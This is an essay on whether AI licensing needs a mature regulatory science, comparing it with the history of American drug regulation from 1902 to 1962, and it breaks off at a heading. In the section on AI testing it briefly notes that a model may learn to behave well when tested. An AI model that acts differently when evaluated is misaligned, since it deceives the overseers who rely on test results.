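# Drug Testing and AI Evaluation: Does Licensing Need a Mature Science First?

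## What a product licence requires of the science behind it

Licensing, also called approval regulation, bars anyone from selling or releasing a product until a regulator has judged the results of required tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how this works for medicines in the United States. A company tests a new molecule first on animals and then on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phase II and III trials examine safety and benefit in patients. The company then sends the results in a very large file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug may go on sale.

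Since 2023 several people have proposed something similar for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the industry, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" at a congressional hearing that year. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, made a similar appeal in October 2026, as Shibu reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). The Trump administration has ruled it out. "There will not be an FDA for AI," its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

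Krishnan complained about red tape, but another objection to AI licensing is that the science isn't ready. In 1962, when Congress required proof that drugs work, the FDA could draw on animal toxicology (the study of how substances harm living things), some pharmacokinetics (the measurement of how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug) and the controlled trial, which compares people who get a treatment with similar people who do not. Regulators of general-purpose AI have nothing as well established. According to this objection, AI licensing should therefore wait until it has a comparable science to rest on.

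That conclusion depends on a fair description of AI testing, an accurate history of drug science, and the principle that a regulator cannot develop the science while already issuing licences. Drug science in 1962 may have been less developed than the argument assumes. Supporters of licensing accept some of the concern that it could come too early. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, lists steps that governments should pursue before they apply it to any model. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

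### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as regulation in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the tests and the decision are necessary. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), points out that many governments require a fee or a form before a business may sell something, but paying a fee involves no experiment. The FDA inspects food products but generally does not have to approve them before sale.

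PYMNTS reports that, some weeks before Krishnan spoke, the federal government forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of an OpenAI model. These actions were vetoes, and would have been licensing decisions only if a rule had required particular tests and the government had based its decisions on the results.

Joining the two powers makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than the firm itself would. A drug company also has a reason to behave well now, because it expects to bring later products to the same agency. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the expense comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. If the science is immature and the tests measure the wrong thing, firms pay for experiments that protect nobody, and the regulator uses the results to block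 good products or approve dangerous ones.

How early the veto should fall is less settled. Carpenter's draft defined approval regulation around the marketing of a product, while the later paper speaks of "subsequent activities" more generally. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which takes the FDA and the American aviation and nuclear regulators as its models, also counts permission to develop a product. There is a practical reason for the wider wording. A failed drug on a company's shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but someone can steal an unreleased AI model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. (A gate that early has an awkward feature: the model does not exist yet, so the regulator would have to judge earlier models, or the laboratory's plans, in its place.)

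Several other instruments resemble licensing and ask less of the science:

- Reporting duties make a developer disclose information but give no one the power to refuse a release. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since repealed, required developers of certain models to report test results to the government. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.
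- An audit is a formal review of a model's performance or of a company's compliance with some standard, by the company or by an outsider. Its findings can feed into a licensing decision. Without a veto, the company still decides what to do about them.
- Liability works after the fact, when a victim sues. It needs no validated test before release, though somebody has to show what caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that this is hard with AI, because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users, and because outsiders often cannot trace a harm to a design choice.

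A country can have all of these at once, as the United States does for medicines. People who think licensing must wait can therefore still support other controls on AI in the meantime, and supporting audits or liability does not by itself mean opposing licensing.

### What "mature" means

Regulatory science is the methods, standards and trained people that a regulator uses to judge whether a product is safe and works. The FDA's strategic plan defines it as the science of developing "new tools, standards, and approaches" for assessing the products the agency regulates. The practice is much older than the name. Nearly half a century after the 1962 law, no American regulator or standards body had yet issued an official definition, according to the National Academies' workshop summary *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science* (2011).

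None of these definitions sets a threshold for when the science becomes mature. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It calls for measurements that are consistent and hold outside the test, theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that researchers keep refining, and institutions that support the work. For the narrower purpose of licensing, maturity means validated methods, agreed endpoints, known error rates and trained reviewers.

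A validated method is a test that researchers have shown to predict the real-world outcome it stands for, with known error rates. Liver damage is an example. Many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, and researchers have studied the danger long enough to develop a set of measurements for it. They also know what the damage can lead to, and Carpenter and Ezell mention the probability that it will require a transplant or cause death. Reviewers can therefore interpret the warning signs they see in a trial.

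Reviewers judge a trial by its endpoints, which are outcomes fixed in advance, such as death within six months. Because the outcomes that matter can take years to appear, regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for them. In diabetes, the usual surrogate is A1C, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months. In some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogates, and Carpenter and Ezell note a continuing debate about the merits of doing so. But even when an endpoint is disputed, everyone knows before the trial starts what will count as success. Without a definition of success, it makes little sense to ask how often a test is wrong.

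Error rates are a matter of arithmetic once the endpoint is fixed. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, and that the injuries are independent of one another. The chance that a trial of n patients shows at least one case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which comes to about 26% for 300 patients and about 95% for 3,000. The smaller trial will probably miss the injury altogether, and the regulator can know this before the trial begins. That is what a known error rate buys: it need not be low, but the regulator can plan around it, for instance by collecting reports after sale. Weidinger and colleagues give the case of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. An American database of adverse events helped researchers to find it, and the finding led to a warning and to changed dosing advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

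Licensing also requires people who can assess the evidence. An FDA drug review includes a statistical review, as Carpenter notes, and scientists and statisticians outside the company routinely help to design, register and analyse the trials. The National Academies' *Strengthening a Workforce for Innovative Regulatory Science in Therapeutics Development* (2012) summarises a workshop on concerns about the supply of such people. To show how many people close supervision can involve, Carpenter and Ezell cite banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

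Drug regulation falls short of its own standard in places. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies after approval. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. A standard of maturity therefore has to be one that working regulators meet in practice, or drug regulation would fail it too.

### The testing condition, and whether AI meets it

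Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. The condition most relevant to the science concerns testing. It requires that regulators can list the harms to look for, that statisticians have well-understood probability models for those harms, and that the harms appear in tests often enough for large-sample statistics to apply. A drug could in principle go wrong in endless ways, but the list is manageable in practice, and reviewers know where to look for most of the risk.

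A reviewer can multiply the probability of each listed harm by its severity, add up the results, and compare the total with the drug's expected benefit. Real reviews are messier, but they have the information this calculation needs.

A reviewer of frontier AI may lack both a list of the possible harms and the probability of each. Carpenter and Ezell begin with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which people can name the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. They say it is not known whether anyone can assign usable probabilities to the risks of AI. A worse problem is what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, in which people cannot list all the possible events. More capable models may open routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

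More testing of the present kind does not obviously help. A common method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. Both methods test scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Institutions went through stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI test results can also mislead in ways that have no close parallel in drug trials. For example, a model may have learned to behave well when tested.

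A tester can run an AI model a million times at modest cost, a sample size no drug trial can match. But the tester chooses the prompts, so those runs may not resemble actual use. Evidence about AI models is also hard to pool. The FDA can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but companies and users modify AI models after release, by training them further or connecting them to other software, and each change may alter the risk.

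These doubts apply more strongly to catastrophes than to everyday errors. Carpenter and Ezell are mainly concerned with catastrophes, for which they find no well-established indicators, and a test cannot safely produce catastrophes in quantity. Everyday errors are common enough to count. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Some harms from AI can therefore be measured, much as a drug trial measures the rate of a side effect. However, the study also gives reason to doubt that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are a valid way to measure them, because the warm models scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

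Two years after Carpenter and Ezell wrote, little had changed on the larger question. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They add that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

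Carpenter and Ezell's remaining conditions are that regulators can identify the product, observe the firms and their tests, and enforce the rules against anyone who goes ahead without approval.

They consider it an empirical question whether the conditions for licensing AI hold, and say that nothing in their analysis "should be construed as an impossibility result". New policies or changes in the industry could create conditions that did not exist in 2024. They also do not assume that the science must come from outside before regulation starts, since by their account drug regulators learned much of it by regulating.

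## 1902 to 1938: drug licensing begins with few tests

In 1902, vaccines and antitoxins became the first medicines that the United States licensed. Manufacturers made smallpox vaccine from infected calves. They made diphtheria antitoxin by injecting a horse with rising doses of diphtheria toxin, drawing its blood and bottling the serum, which neutralised the toxin in a sick child. Both products were great medical advances, but in 1901 both were suspected of spreading tetanus.

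That autumn, antitoxin from the St. Louis health department killed thirteen children. One of the department's horses had developed tetanus a few days after a bleeding. The older stock had run out, so staff sent out the horse's serum under an earlier date and skipped the existing guinea pig test. In Camden, New Jersey, about eighty recently vaccinated people caught tetanus, and eleven died. The local health board blamed infection of the vaccination wounds, others suspected the vaccine, and nobody established the cause.

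### The 1902 Act and the guinea pig test

The Biologics Control Act of 1902 barred the interstate sale of vaccines, antitoxins and similar products unless the maker held an annual licence from what later became the Public Health Service. The service inspected factories, and its Hygienic Laboratory tested samples. Inspectors recommended licences for six of the first ten plants they visited, and several other makers closed rather than submit to inspection. The large manufacturers welcomed the regulation because they feared that cities and states would otherwise take over production. Parke-Davis of Detroit wrote to the service that, in its view, the rules could not be too strict.

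The service's best test measured the strength of an antitoxin. A technician mixed a known amount of diphtheria toxin with varying amounts of antitoxin, injected the mixtures into guinea pigs, and determined how much antitoxin was needed to keep the animals alive. The antitoxin worked the same way in patients, by neutralising the toxin, so the test was close to a validated method.

Even here the licence came before the official standard. The 1902 Act gave no clear authority to set potency standards. Manufacturers and pharmacists asked the service for a reference antitoxin to measure their own against, and it began issuing one in April 1905. By 1917 its only standards were for diphtheria antitoxin, tetanus antitoxin and, tentatively, typhoid vaccine. Its first manufacturing rule, in 1906, required makers to check every lot of smallpox vaccine for bacteria.

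The service had failed to develop a standard for serums against meningitis, pneumonia and dysentery, and the commercial versions were worse than the originals from the Rockefeller Institute, a medical research centre in New York. So the laboratory's director proposed comparing each commercial lot with Rockefeller samples. In December 1917 the service began asking manufacturers to hold back every lot until the laboratory had cleared it, though it doubted that it had the legal power to insist. By 1932 it was clearing every lot of every licensed product.

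The Act did not require a product to work, but a licence number on the label looked like a government endorsement. Officials therefore read the Act narrowly, to license as few worthless products as they could. They refused to license a "serum" of urea and mercury, sold for "blood poison", on the contrived ground that the applicant had bought the ingredients from outside suppliers. They did better on cleanliness, for which they had tests. By their own account, contamination fell sharply and badly sore arms after vaccination became unusual.

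### Other drugs: seizure after sale, and expert opinion

Nobody needed a licence to sell other kinds of drug. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 defined adulterated and misbranded products and let the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, seize them once they were in interstate trade. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the American Medical Association (AMA) had pressed for the law to include some form of drug review but failed. The Act took its purity standards from two existing reference books, the *U.S. Pharmacopeia* and the *National Formulary*.

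Chemistry suited this kind of enforcement because a chemist could check whether a bottle's contents matched its label. The bureau could also study what drugs did to animals. According to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, its drug division had a pharmacological laboratory by 1908, which at first worked mostly on caffeine. But the old law did not prohibit harmful drugs, as Cavers notes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, and a lethal one could stay on sale if it met its own standard of strength and carried no false label. In 1934 the agency began investigating diet products containing dinitrophenol, which raised the metabolic rate to dangerous levels and caused many deaths, but it could only post warnings.

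Meanwhile, from 1905, the AMA's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry evaluated drugs for a fee. Only drugs it accepted could carry the association's seal or be advertised in its journal. The chemical side of the work was solid. For an early report on headache remedies, the Council's chemists bought sealed packages in several cities and had at least two people analyse each product. Some makers described their products as chemical compounds, but all turned out to be mixtures containing between 43% and 76% acetanilide, a painkiller that depresses the heart.

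Judging whether a drug helped patients was harder. Junod writes that the Council would have liked clinical studies, but it had no money to support them and the AMA did not authorise it to require them. It relied heavily on the opinions of its members, who were respected specialists and scientists. One example is its report on Anasarcin, a remedy for dropsy (swelling from retained fluid). The advertised effects matched those of squill, a plant drug whose action on the heart pharmacologists already knew. Without a trial in patients, the reviewers concluded that squill produced the effects. They called some of the maker's advice dangerous and refused recognition. Junod considers the reliance on specialists progressive for its time, since the alternative was anecdotes from private practitioners.

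### Banbar and the grateful dead

In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a worthless cancer treatment, that the 1906 Act did not cover false therapeutic claims. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller meant to defraud. Officials therefore had to prove intent, which was slow. Cavers mentions a horse liniment whose makers sold it for tuberculosis; the government spent ten years and $75,000 getting that claim off the label.

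Banbar, sold as a cure for diabetes, was made of milk sugar and horsetail, a weed. It was harmless, but some diabetics took it in place of insulin, which had been saving lives since the early 1920s. When the FDA seized the product, its maker produced thank-you letters from customers. According to Junod, officials responded by taking a representative group of the letters and matching each one with the writer's death certificate, which gave diabetes as the cause of death.

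According to the FDA's *100 Years of Insulin*, the maker won because he convinced the jury that he believed in Banbar, and there was no offence without fraud. The product stayed on sale until the law changed in 1938.

The death certificates were crude as research because they covered only people who had written letters, with no count of everyone who took Banbar and no comparison group. This hardly mattered for diabetes, because doctors knew what happened to diabetics with insulin and without it, and people who relied on Banbar were dying as if untreated. The James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments, gives insulin as an example of an effect so dramatic that nobody needed carefully controlled research to detect it. The law, however, made the case depend on what the seller believed, so a better study would probably not have changed the outcome.

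### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections, and companies sold it as capsules and tablets. The S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell it as a liquid. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) gives the recipe as 10% sulfanilamide, 16% water and 72% diethylene glycol, a solvent chemically related to antifreeze, with raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel among the flavourings. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and smell. The company then shipped 240 gallons across the country before anyone had tested the mixture on an animal or a person.

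In October 1937 six patients in Tulsa, Oklahoma, died of kidney failure. The FDA assigned most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the case and recovered nearly all the remaining stock of Massengill's elixir. Akst puts the final toll at 105 people, 34 of them children. (Cavers, writing in 1938, put it at no fewer than 73 and perhaps more than 90.) The agency could legally seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" instead of a solution. An elixir should contain alcohol, and this one did not, so it was misbranded.

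The science needed to prevent these deaths already existed. Cavers writes that animal tests would have revealed the danger, and so would a search of the published literature. He concedes that the stronger food and drug bills then before Congress, the first of which he had helped to draft in 1933, might well not have stopped the disaster. They would have made a dangerous drug easier to seize, but only after it was on sale. There was still no duty to test drugs before selling them, but a proposal for one soon reached Congress.

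### How the 1938 Act worked

The first version, from Senator Royal Copeland, would have kept a new drug off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had found it "not unsafe for use". The version that became law, in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938, let the drug go on sale unless the Secretary objected in time. Cavers's summary of the provisions gives this sequence:

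1. The company filed a new drug application. It had to include full reports of the safety investigations, the drug's components and composition, the manufacturing methods and controls, samples if asked for, and the proposed label.
2. The government had 60 days to act. The Secretary could extend this, by notice, to 180 days from the date of filing.
3. To block the drug, the Secretary had to hold a hearing and issue an order based on at least one of four findings: the safety tests were inadequate; their results showed the drug to be unsafe or did not show it to be safe; the manufacturing process could not maintain its quality; or there was too little information to judge.
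4. If no order came, the application took effect and the company could sell.

A "new drug" was, roughly, one that qualified experts did not yet generally recognise as safe for the use on its label, or one that had passed investigations but had seen little actual use. Products already on the market under the old law were exempt as long as their makers recommended them for the same uses. The Secretary could later suspend an application if new evidence showed the drug was unsafe, and a company could appeal to a federal court against a refusal or suspension.

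The burden of proof was on the company, whose application could be refused if its tests left the question of safety open. But the government had to act within 60 days. Junod says there was no true requirement for FDA approval, and that the default position was "approval". This was a weak form of licensing by the definition used here, since a regulator that had judged nothing by the deadline had in effect approved the drug. The deadline mattered because the drug division received more than 1,200 applications in the first year. If they arrived evenly, about 200 would have been within their 60 days on any given day. Congress removed the default in 1962.

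The Act set few requirements for the tests themselves. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug was safe, but listed no methods. It set no number of patients and required no comparison group. A company did not have to study a drug in animals before giving it to people, although reviewers could ask for animal studies, including autopsies, as part of the safety review. Companies also did not have to show that a drug worked. For the most serious diseases, however, officials treated worthless drugs as unsafe, and Junod reports that they kept many cancer and diabetes products off the market this way. This was reasonable because, as Banbar had shown, a useless drug can kill someone who takes it instead of an effective one.

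### What a reviewer could draw on in 1938

Reviewers had some earlier work to build on. The agency had been running animal experiments for thirty years and had given its pharmacologists their own office in 1935. From 1926 to 1930 it had supplied standard samples of drugs such as digitalis, a heart medicine, so that laboratories measuring a drug's strength by its effect on living tissue or animals could check their results against a common reference. Insulin was controlled more strictly. The University of Toronto held the patent and used it to make every licensed manufacturer test each batch, send in a sample, and get approval from the university's insulin committee before selling the batch. In effect, the university had been running a licensing system based on a good test since the early 1920s.

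These methods worked best for checking a drug's identity, purity and strength and for detecting gross poisoning. They were much less useful for detecting rare injuries or harm that built up over months, or for judging whether a drug did more good than letting the disease run its natural course. Those questions called for organised studies in patients, which were only getting started, and standardised toxicology and the randomised trial came later still. Junod describes "cooperative investigations" from the 1920s onwards, in which doctors pooled standardised observations of hundreds of patients to avoid the errors of individuals working alone. The courts had held such work back. As late as 1934 state courts still tended to treat a departure from accepted practice as malpractice, and it was not until 1935 that the Michigan Supreme Court accepted that medicine needed some experimentation, provided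 that the patient consented and the doctor did not stray too far from accepted methods.

Cavers and his fellow drafters did not propose a full licensing system in 1933. In the months after the 1938 Act passed, he wrote that Congress would never have passed such a system, and that it was questionable whether the scientific and administrative problems were "as yet susceptible of solution". By then Congress had given the FDA a narrower power, over the safety of new drugs only, without waiting for those problems to be solved.

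Junod concludes that the agency's authority grew because of disasters, and that the methods for evaluating safety and efficacy "did not accelerate in tandem". That seems mostly right for 1938, but the new review did have a method for its most urgent task, since an ordinary animal test could have caught the gross poisoning that led to the Act. It lacked methods for most of its other tasks. The wording of the Act allowed for this, because a test that was not "reasonably applicable" in 1938 could become so once researchers had developed it, and the FDA could then expect it of companies without going back to Congress.

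## 1938 to 1962: toxicology, pharmacokinetics and controlled trials develop

The 1938 Act required companies to test new drugs for safety but did not specify any tests. Scientists developed many of the methods over the next 24 years, but by 1962 toxicology, pharmacokinetics and the controlled trial had advanced to quite different degrees, and the FDA had very few people who could judge any of them. A method can also exist in a few research hospitals while most companies ignore it, and companies can use a method for years without any regulator requiring it. The period therefore only partly supports the argument that AI licensing should wait because drug regulators had a science to rely on by 1962.

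### Animal tests

Toxicologists used to compare poisons by the smallest dose that killed an animal. This number depends a good deal on luck, because a single frail animal can lower it, and testing more animals makes it likelier that one will be frail. In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan plotted the percentage of animals that died at each dose and proposed using the median lethal dose, or LD50, which is the dose that kills half of them. *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* explains that this approach starts from the fact that individuals differ in susceptibility.

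Suppose a laboratory gives single doses of a drug to three groups of ten mice. One mouse dies at 100 mg per kilogram of body weight, five die at 200 and nine at 400. The LD50, the dose that kills half the animals, is about 200 mg per kilogram. A drug with an LD50 of 20 would be ten times as poisonous by this measure. The test originally used up to 100 animals per substance, according to *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences*, and several regulatory systems later required it routinely.

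An LD50 test measures only deaths from a single dose. Patients take drugs for weeks or years, so toxicologists also dosed animals daily for months (in rats, sometimes for most of the animal's life) and then examined their organs. They used these studies to find the highest dose at which they saw no harm. They also used other tests to detect particular injuries. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* describes how FDA scientists developed tests for eye and skin irritation in rabbits, while researchers at the National Cancer Institute began work on mouse tests for substances that cause cancer.

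The FDA published its first guidance to industry, *Procedures for the Appraisal of the Toxicity of Chemicals in Food*, in 1949. It became known as the "black book". Agency scientists published a version that also covered drugs and cosmetics in 1955, 17 years after the government began reviewing new drugs. A book followed in 1959, the FDA's *Appraisal of the safety of chemicals in foods, drugs, and cosmetics*. Guidance of this kind describes what reviewers expect but does not oblige companies to follow it.

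The agency's scientists had to get from a rat to a person somehow. Two of them, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed a simple rule:

acceptable daily dose = highest dose with no observed harm ÷ 100

If rats show no injury at 50 mg per kilogram per day, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 mg per kilogram, or 30 mg a day for someone who weighs 60 kg.

The factor of 100 was a guess, and *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces how it spread. In 1957 an expert committee of two United Nations agencies adopted it for food additives "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee expected it to cover differences between species, the small number of animals in a test, illness among consumers, uncertainty about how much people eat, and the possibility that additives make each other more harmful.

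Decades later, toxicologists split the factor of 100 into 10 for differences between animals and people and 10 for variation among people, and looked for data to support the split. One of them, Renwick, conceded in 1993 that his limited data would justify a factor of 10 for one part alone of the difference between species. He still chose values that multiplied to 100, because this "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

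A dose with no observed harm can still be harmful. If none of 20 rats shows an injury, the true rate could still be about 14%, since a study of that size would miss an injury that common about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Martin and colleagues note that some doses recorded as harmless are associated with effects as large as 25%. Small studies also tend to produce higher "safe" doses than large ones, which rewards companies for running smaller studies.

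The rule was less useful for drugs than for food because a drug, unlike a preservative, has to act on the body. Suppose the drug in the example only works at 300 mg a day. The harmless dose in rats, scaled up by weight, is 3,000 mg for a 60 kg person, so the margin is 10. Whether that is enough depends on how ill the patient is and how well the drug works. Companies did not yet have to show how well their drugs worked.

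The FDA had much better tests for a few products, and the law on those products was strict. From 1941 the FDA tested every batch of insulin for purity, strength, quality and identity before sale, and from 1945 it did much the same for penicillin, according to the FDA's history of its drug centre. Congress later added other antibiotics. These tests checked whether a factory had made a known product properly, which is easier than finding out whether a new product is safe. Even this kind of check could fail, as in 1955, when investigators linked about 260 cases of polio to vaccine whose maker thought it had killed the virus.

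### What the animal tests missed

A study of a few dozen animals is unlikely to reveal a rare injury. In the early 1950s doctors found that chloramphenicol, an antibiotic already on sale, could cause fatal blood disorders. In response, the FDA started a pilot program in 1955 in which hospitals and pharmacies reported bad reactions to drugs, and it expanded the program in 1957. The agency was learning that some harms show up only when a drug is in use. But reporting was voluntary and reports were scarce, so the FDA did not yet have a good way to count those harms.

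The most damaging gap concerned the fetus. Thalidomide, a German sedative, went on sale in 1957. It seemed so harmless that West Germans could buy it without a prescription (Warsh, 2018), and many women took it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By then doctors had linked it to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies.

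Scientists already had some idea that drugs could cross the placenta. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes thalidomide as having "solidified" the view that the placenta was dangerously permeable, and as having turned teratology, the science of birth defects, into a specialism in great demand. So the field existed, but drug companies had seen little need for it, and the standard tests did not include dosing pregnant animals and examining their young. (Such a test might not have been enough. Researchers later found that ordinary rats and mice largely resist thalidomide's effects on the fetus, while rabbits do not. A company that had tested pregnant rats could well have passed the drug.)

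*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, argues that animals predict human reactions poorly and that nobody ever validated them as substitutes for people in toxicity studies. The point about validation seems right for 1962. Toxicologists did not know the error rates of their tests, and the FDA had a safety factor of 100 but no count of how often drugs that passed went on to injure people. The claim about poor prediction seems too strong for gross poisoning, because, as Cavers pointed out, animal tests would probably have caught the 1937 elixir.

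### Pharmacokinetics

Two people can take the same dose and end up with very different amounts of drug in their blood. Pharmacokinetics explains why, mostly with two quantities. Clearance (CL) is the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of the drug each hour. Half-life is the time it takes for the concentration to fall by half. For a drug that the body removes at a constant fraction per hour, they are related like this:

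half-life = 0.693 × V ÷ CL

Here V is the volume through which the drug appears to spread. A drug with a V of 40 litres and a clearance of 4 litres an hour has a half-life of about 7 hours. After a 400 mg injection, its concentration starts at 10 mg per litre and falls to 5 after 7 hours and 0.9 after a day, so very little is left when the next daily dose is due.

A patient with damaged kidneys who takes the same daily dose might clear only 2 litres an hour. The half-life doubles to about 14 hours, and 3 mg per litre remains after the first day, so the drug builds up. Over the long run, the average concentration equals the dose per hour divided by the clearance, which is 16.7 ÷ 4, or about 4.2 mg per litre, in the first patient and about 8.3 in the second. If the drug starts to do damage at 7 mg per litre, the dose that suits the first patient slowly poisons the second. An LD50 does not measure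 this risk. Differences in clearance also complicate the safety margin, since a rat may clear a drug much faster than a person does.

Much of the theory of pharmacokinetics is as old as the FDA's power to review drugs. In 1937 the Swedish physiologist Torsten Teorell published equations for how drugs move between blood and tissues, and in 1953 the German paediatrician Friedrich Hartmut Dost introduced the word "pharmacokinetics". American researchers also did some practical work during the Second World War, when they measured blood levels of atabrine, a malaria drug that leaves the body very slowly, and used the results to work out a large starting course followed by small daily doses.

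There are fewer signs of pharmacokinetics in regulation. The 1938 Act's requirements for an application did not mention blood levels, though FDA reviewers could still ask about them. In 1960 the three people who reviewed thalidomide judged the data on its absorption and excretion inadequate, so they evidently thought a company ought to have such data. But rules on drug levels came only after 1962, and seven years after that year's law a board of the National Academy of Sciences was still publishing advice on how to apply metabolic data to the evaluation of drugs. It is about right to credit the FDA of 1962 with "some pharmacokinetics", since a well-trained reviewer might raise the topic but the agency had no general standard for it.

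### The streptomycin trial

Many patients with tuberculosis of the lungs recover without treatment, so doctors can easily mistake a useless treatment for an effective one. Doctors gave patients sanocrysin, a gold compound, from 1925, and it stayed popular for about a decade. In 1931 a team in Detroit divided 24 patients into two closely matched groups and flipped a coin to decide which group got sanocrysin and which got injections of distilled water. The patients on water did better. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes sanocrysin as the most notorious of the poorly tested treatments that later researchers cited when they argued for control groups.

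Streptomycin, which Albert Schatz isolated at Rutgers University in 1943, was much more promising. It worked in guinea pigs, and early results in patients were encouraging. Britain was short of dollars and initially bought 50 kg for the Medical Research Council (MRC), the state body that funds medical research. The MRC gave some of it to patients with two forms of tuberculosis that had almost always been fatal. It used no control group for these patients, because any recovery was evidence that the drug worked. The MRC did need a control group to test the drug on tuberculosis of the lungs.

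The trial admitted patients aged 15 to 30 with rapidly advancing disease in both lungs who were unsuitable for treatment by collapsing the lung. Doctors sent patients' details to a central office. If a panel accepted a patient, staff opened the next sealed, numbered envelope for that hospital and the patient's sex. The card inside assigned the patient either to streptomycin with bed rest or to bed rest alone. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had set the order of the cards from random numbers, and neither the doctors nor the trial's coordinator knew it. Earlier trials had often treated every other patient, so doctors knew what the next patient would get, and this could affect whom they admitted.

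Crofton (2004), who ran the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, gives the results in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*.

| | Streptomycin and bed rest | Bed rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 55 | 52 |
| Deaths in the first six months | 4 (7%) | 15 (29%) |
| Deaths in the next six months | 8 | 9 |
| Deaths within a year | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |

If streptomycin had done nothing, a gap as wide as the one at six months would appear by chance in fewer than one trial in 100. Such a strong result was possible with only 107 patients because so many of the untreated ones died. A trial of a drug that cut deaths from 2% to 1% would have needed thousands of patients.

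The trial was not double-blind, since at least the staff knew who was getting the drug. Streptomycin had to be injected, and the researchers did not want to give the control patients placebo injections. The two groups were also usually in different wards. However, nobody told the patients that they were in a trial, and neither the three specialists who graded the monthly chest X-rays nor the bacteriologists knew which group each patient was in. Death is also hard to misjudge, so the lack of blinding probably mattered little here, though it would matter a great deal in a trial of a painkiller or a sedative. The MRC already knew how to run a blinded trial. *A change in scientific approach* (1999) calls its 1943–44 test of patulin for the common cold arguably the first modern double-blind trial of a curative drug in the general population.

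Hill's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis showed that the drug saved lives in the short term but that doctors could not rely on it alone. Junod writes that Hill showed conclusively that the drug could cure the disease, but Crofton, who watched the patients, makes a more limited claim. At six months, laboratories could still grow the bacteria from 47 of the 55 streptomycin patients. Many improved and then got worse as their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month, and the MRC cut the planned six months of treatment to four. Later trials found that combining streptomycin with a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, worked far better and reduced resistance.

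The Medical Research Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) became a landmark partly because it described in detail how the researchers had used sealed envelopes to keep anyone from foreseeing which treatment a patient would get. The envelopes were used partly for scientific rigour and partly to spare the MRC's clinicians from choosing who got the drug, which patients and their doctors were pressing the government to supply. Yoshioka found that the word "random" did not appear in the MRC's streptomycin files for 1946. Without that pressure, the MRC sometimes went back to assigning patients alternately, even in later streptomycin trials.

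### What companies sent to the FDA

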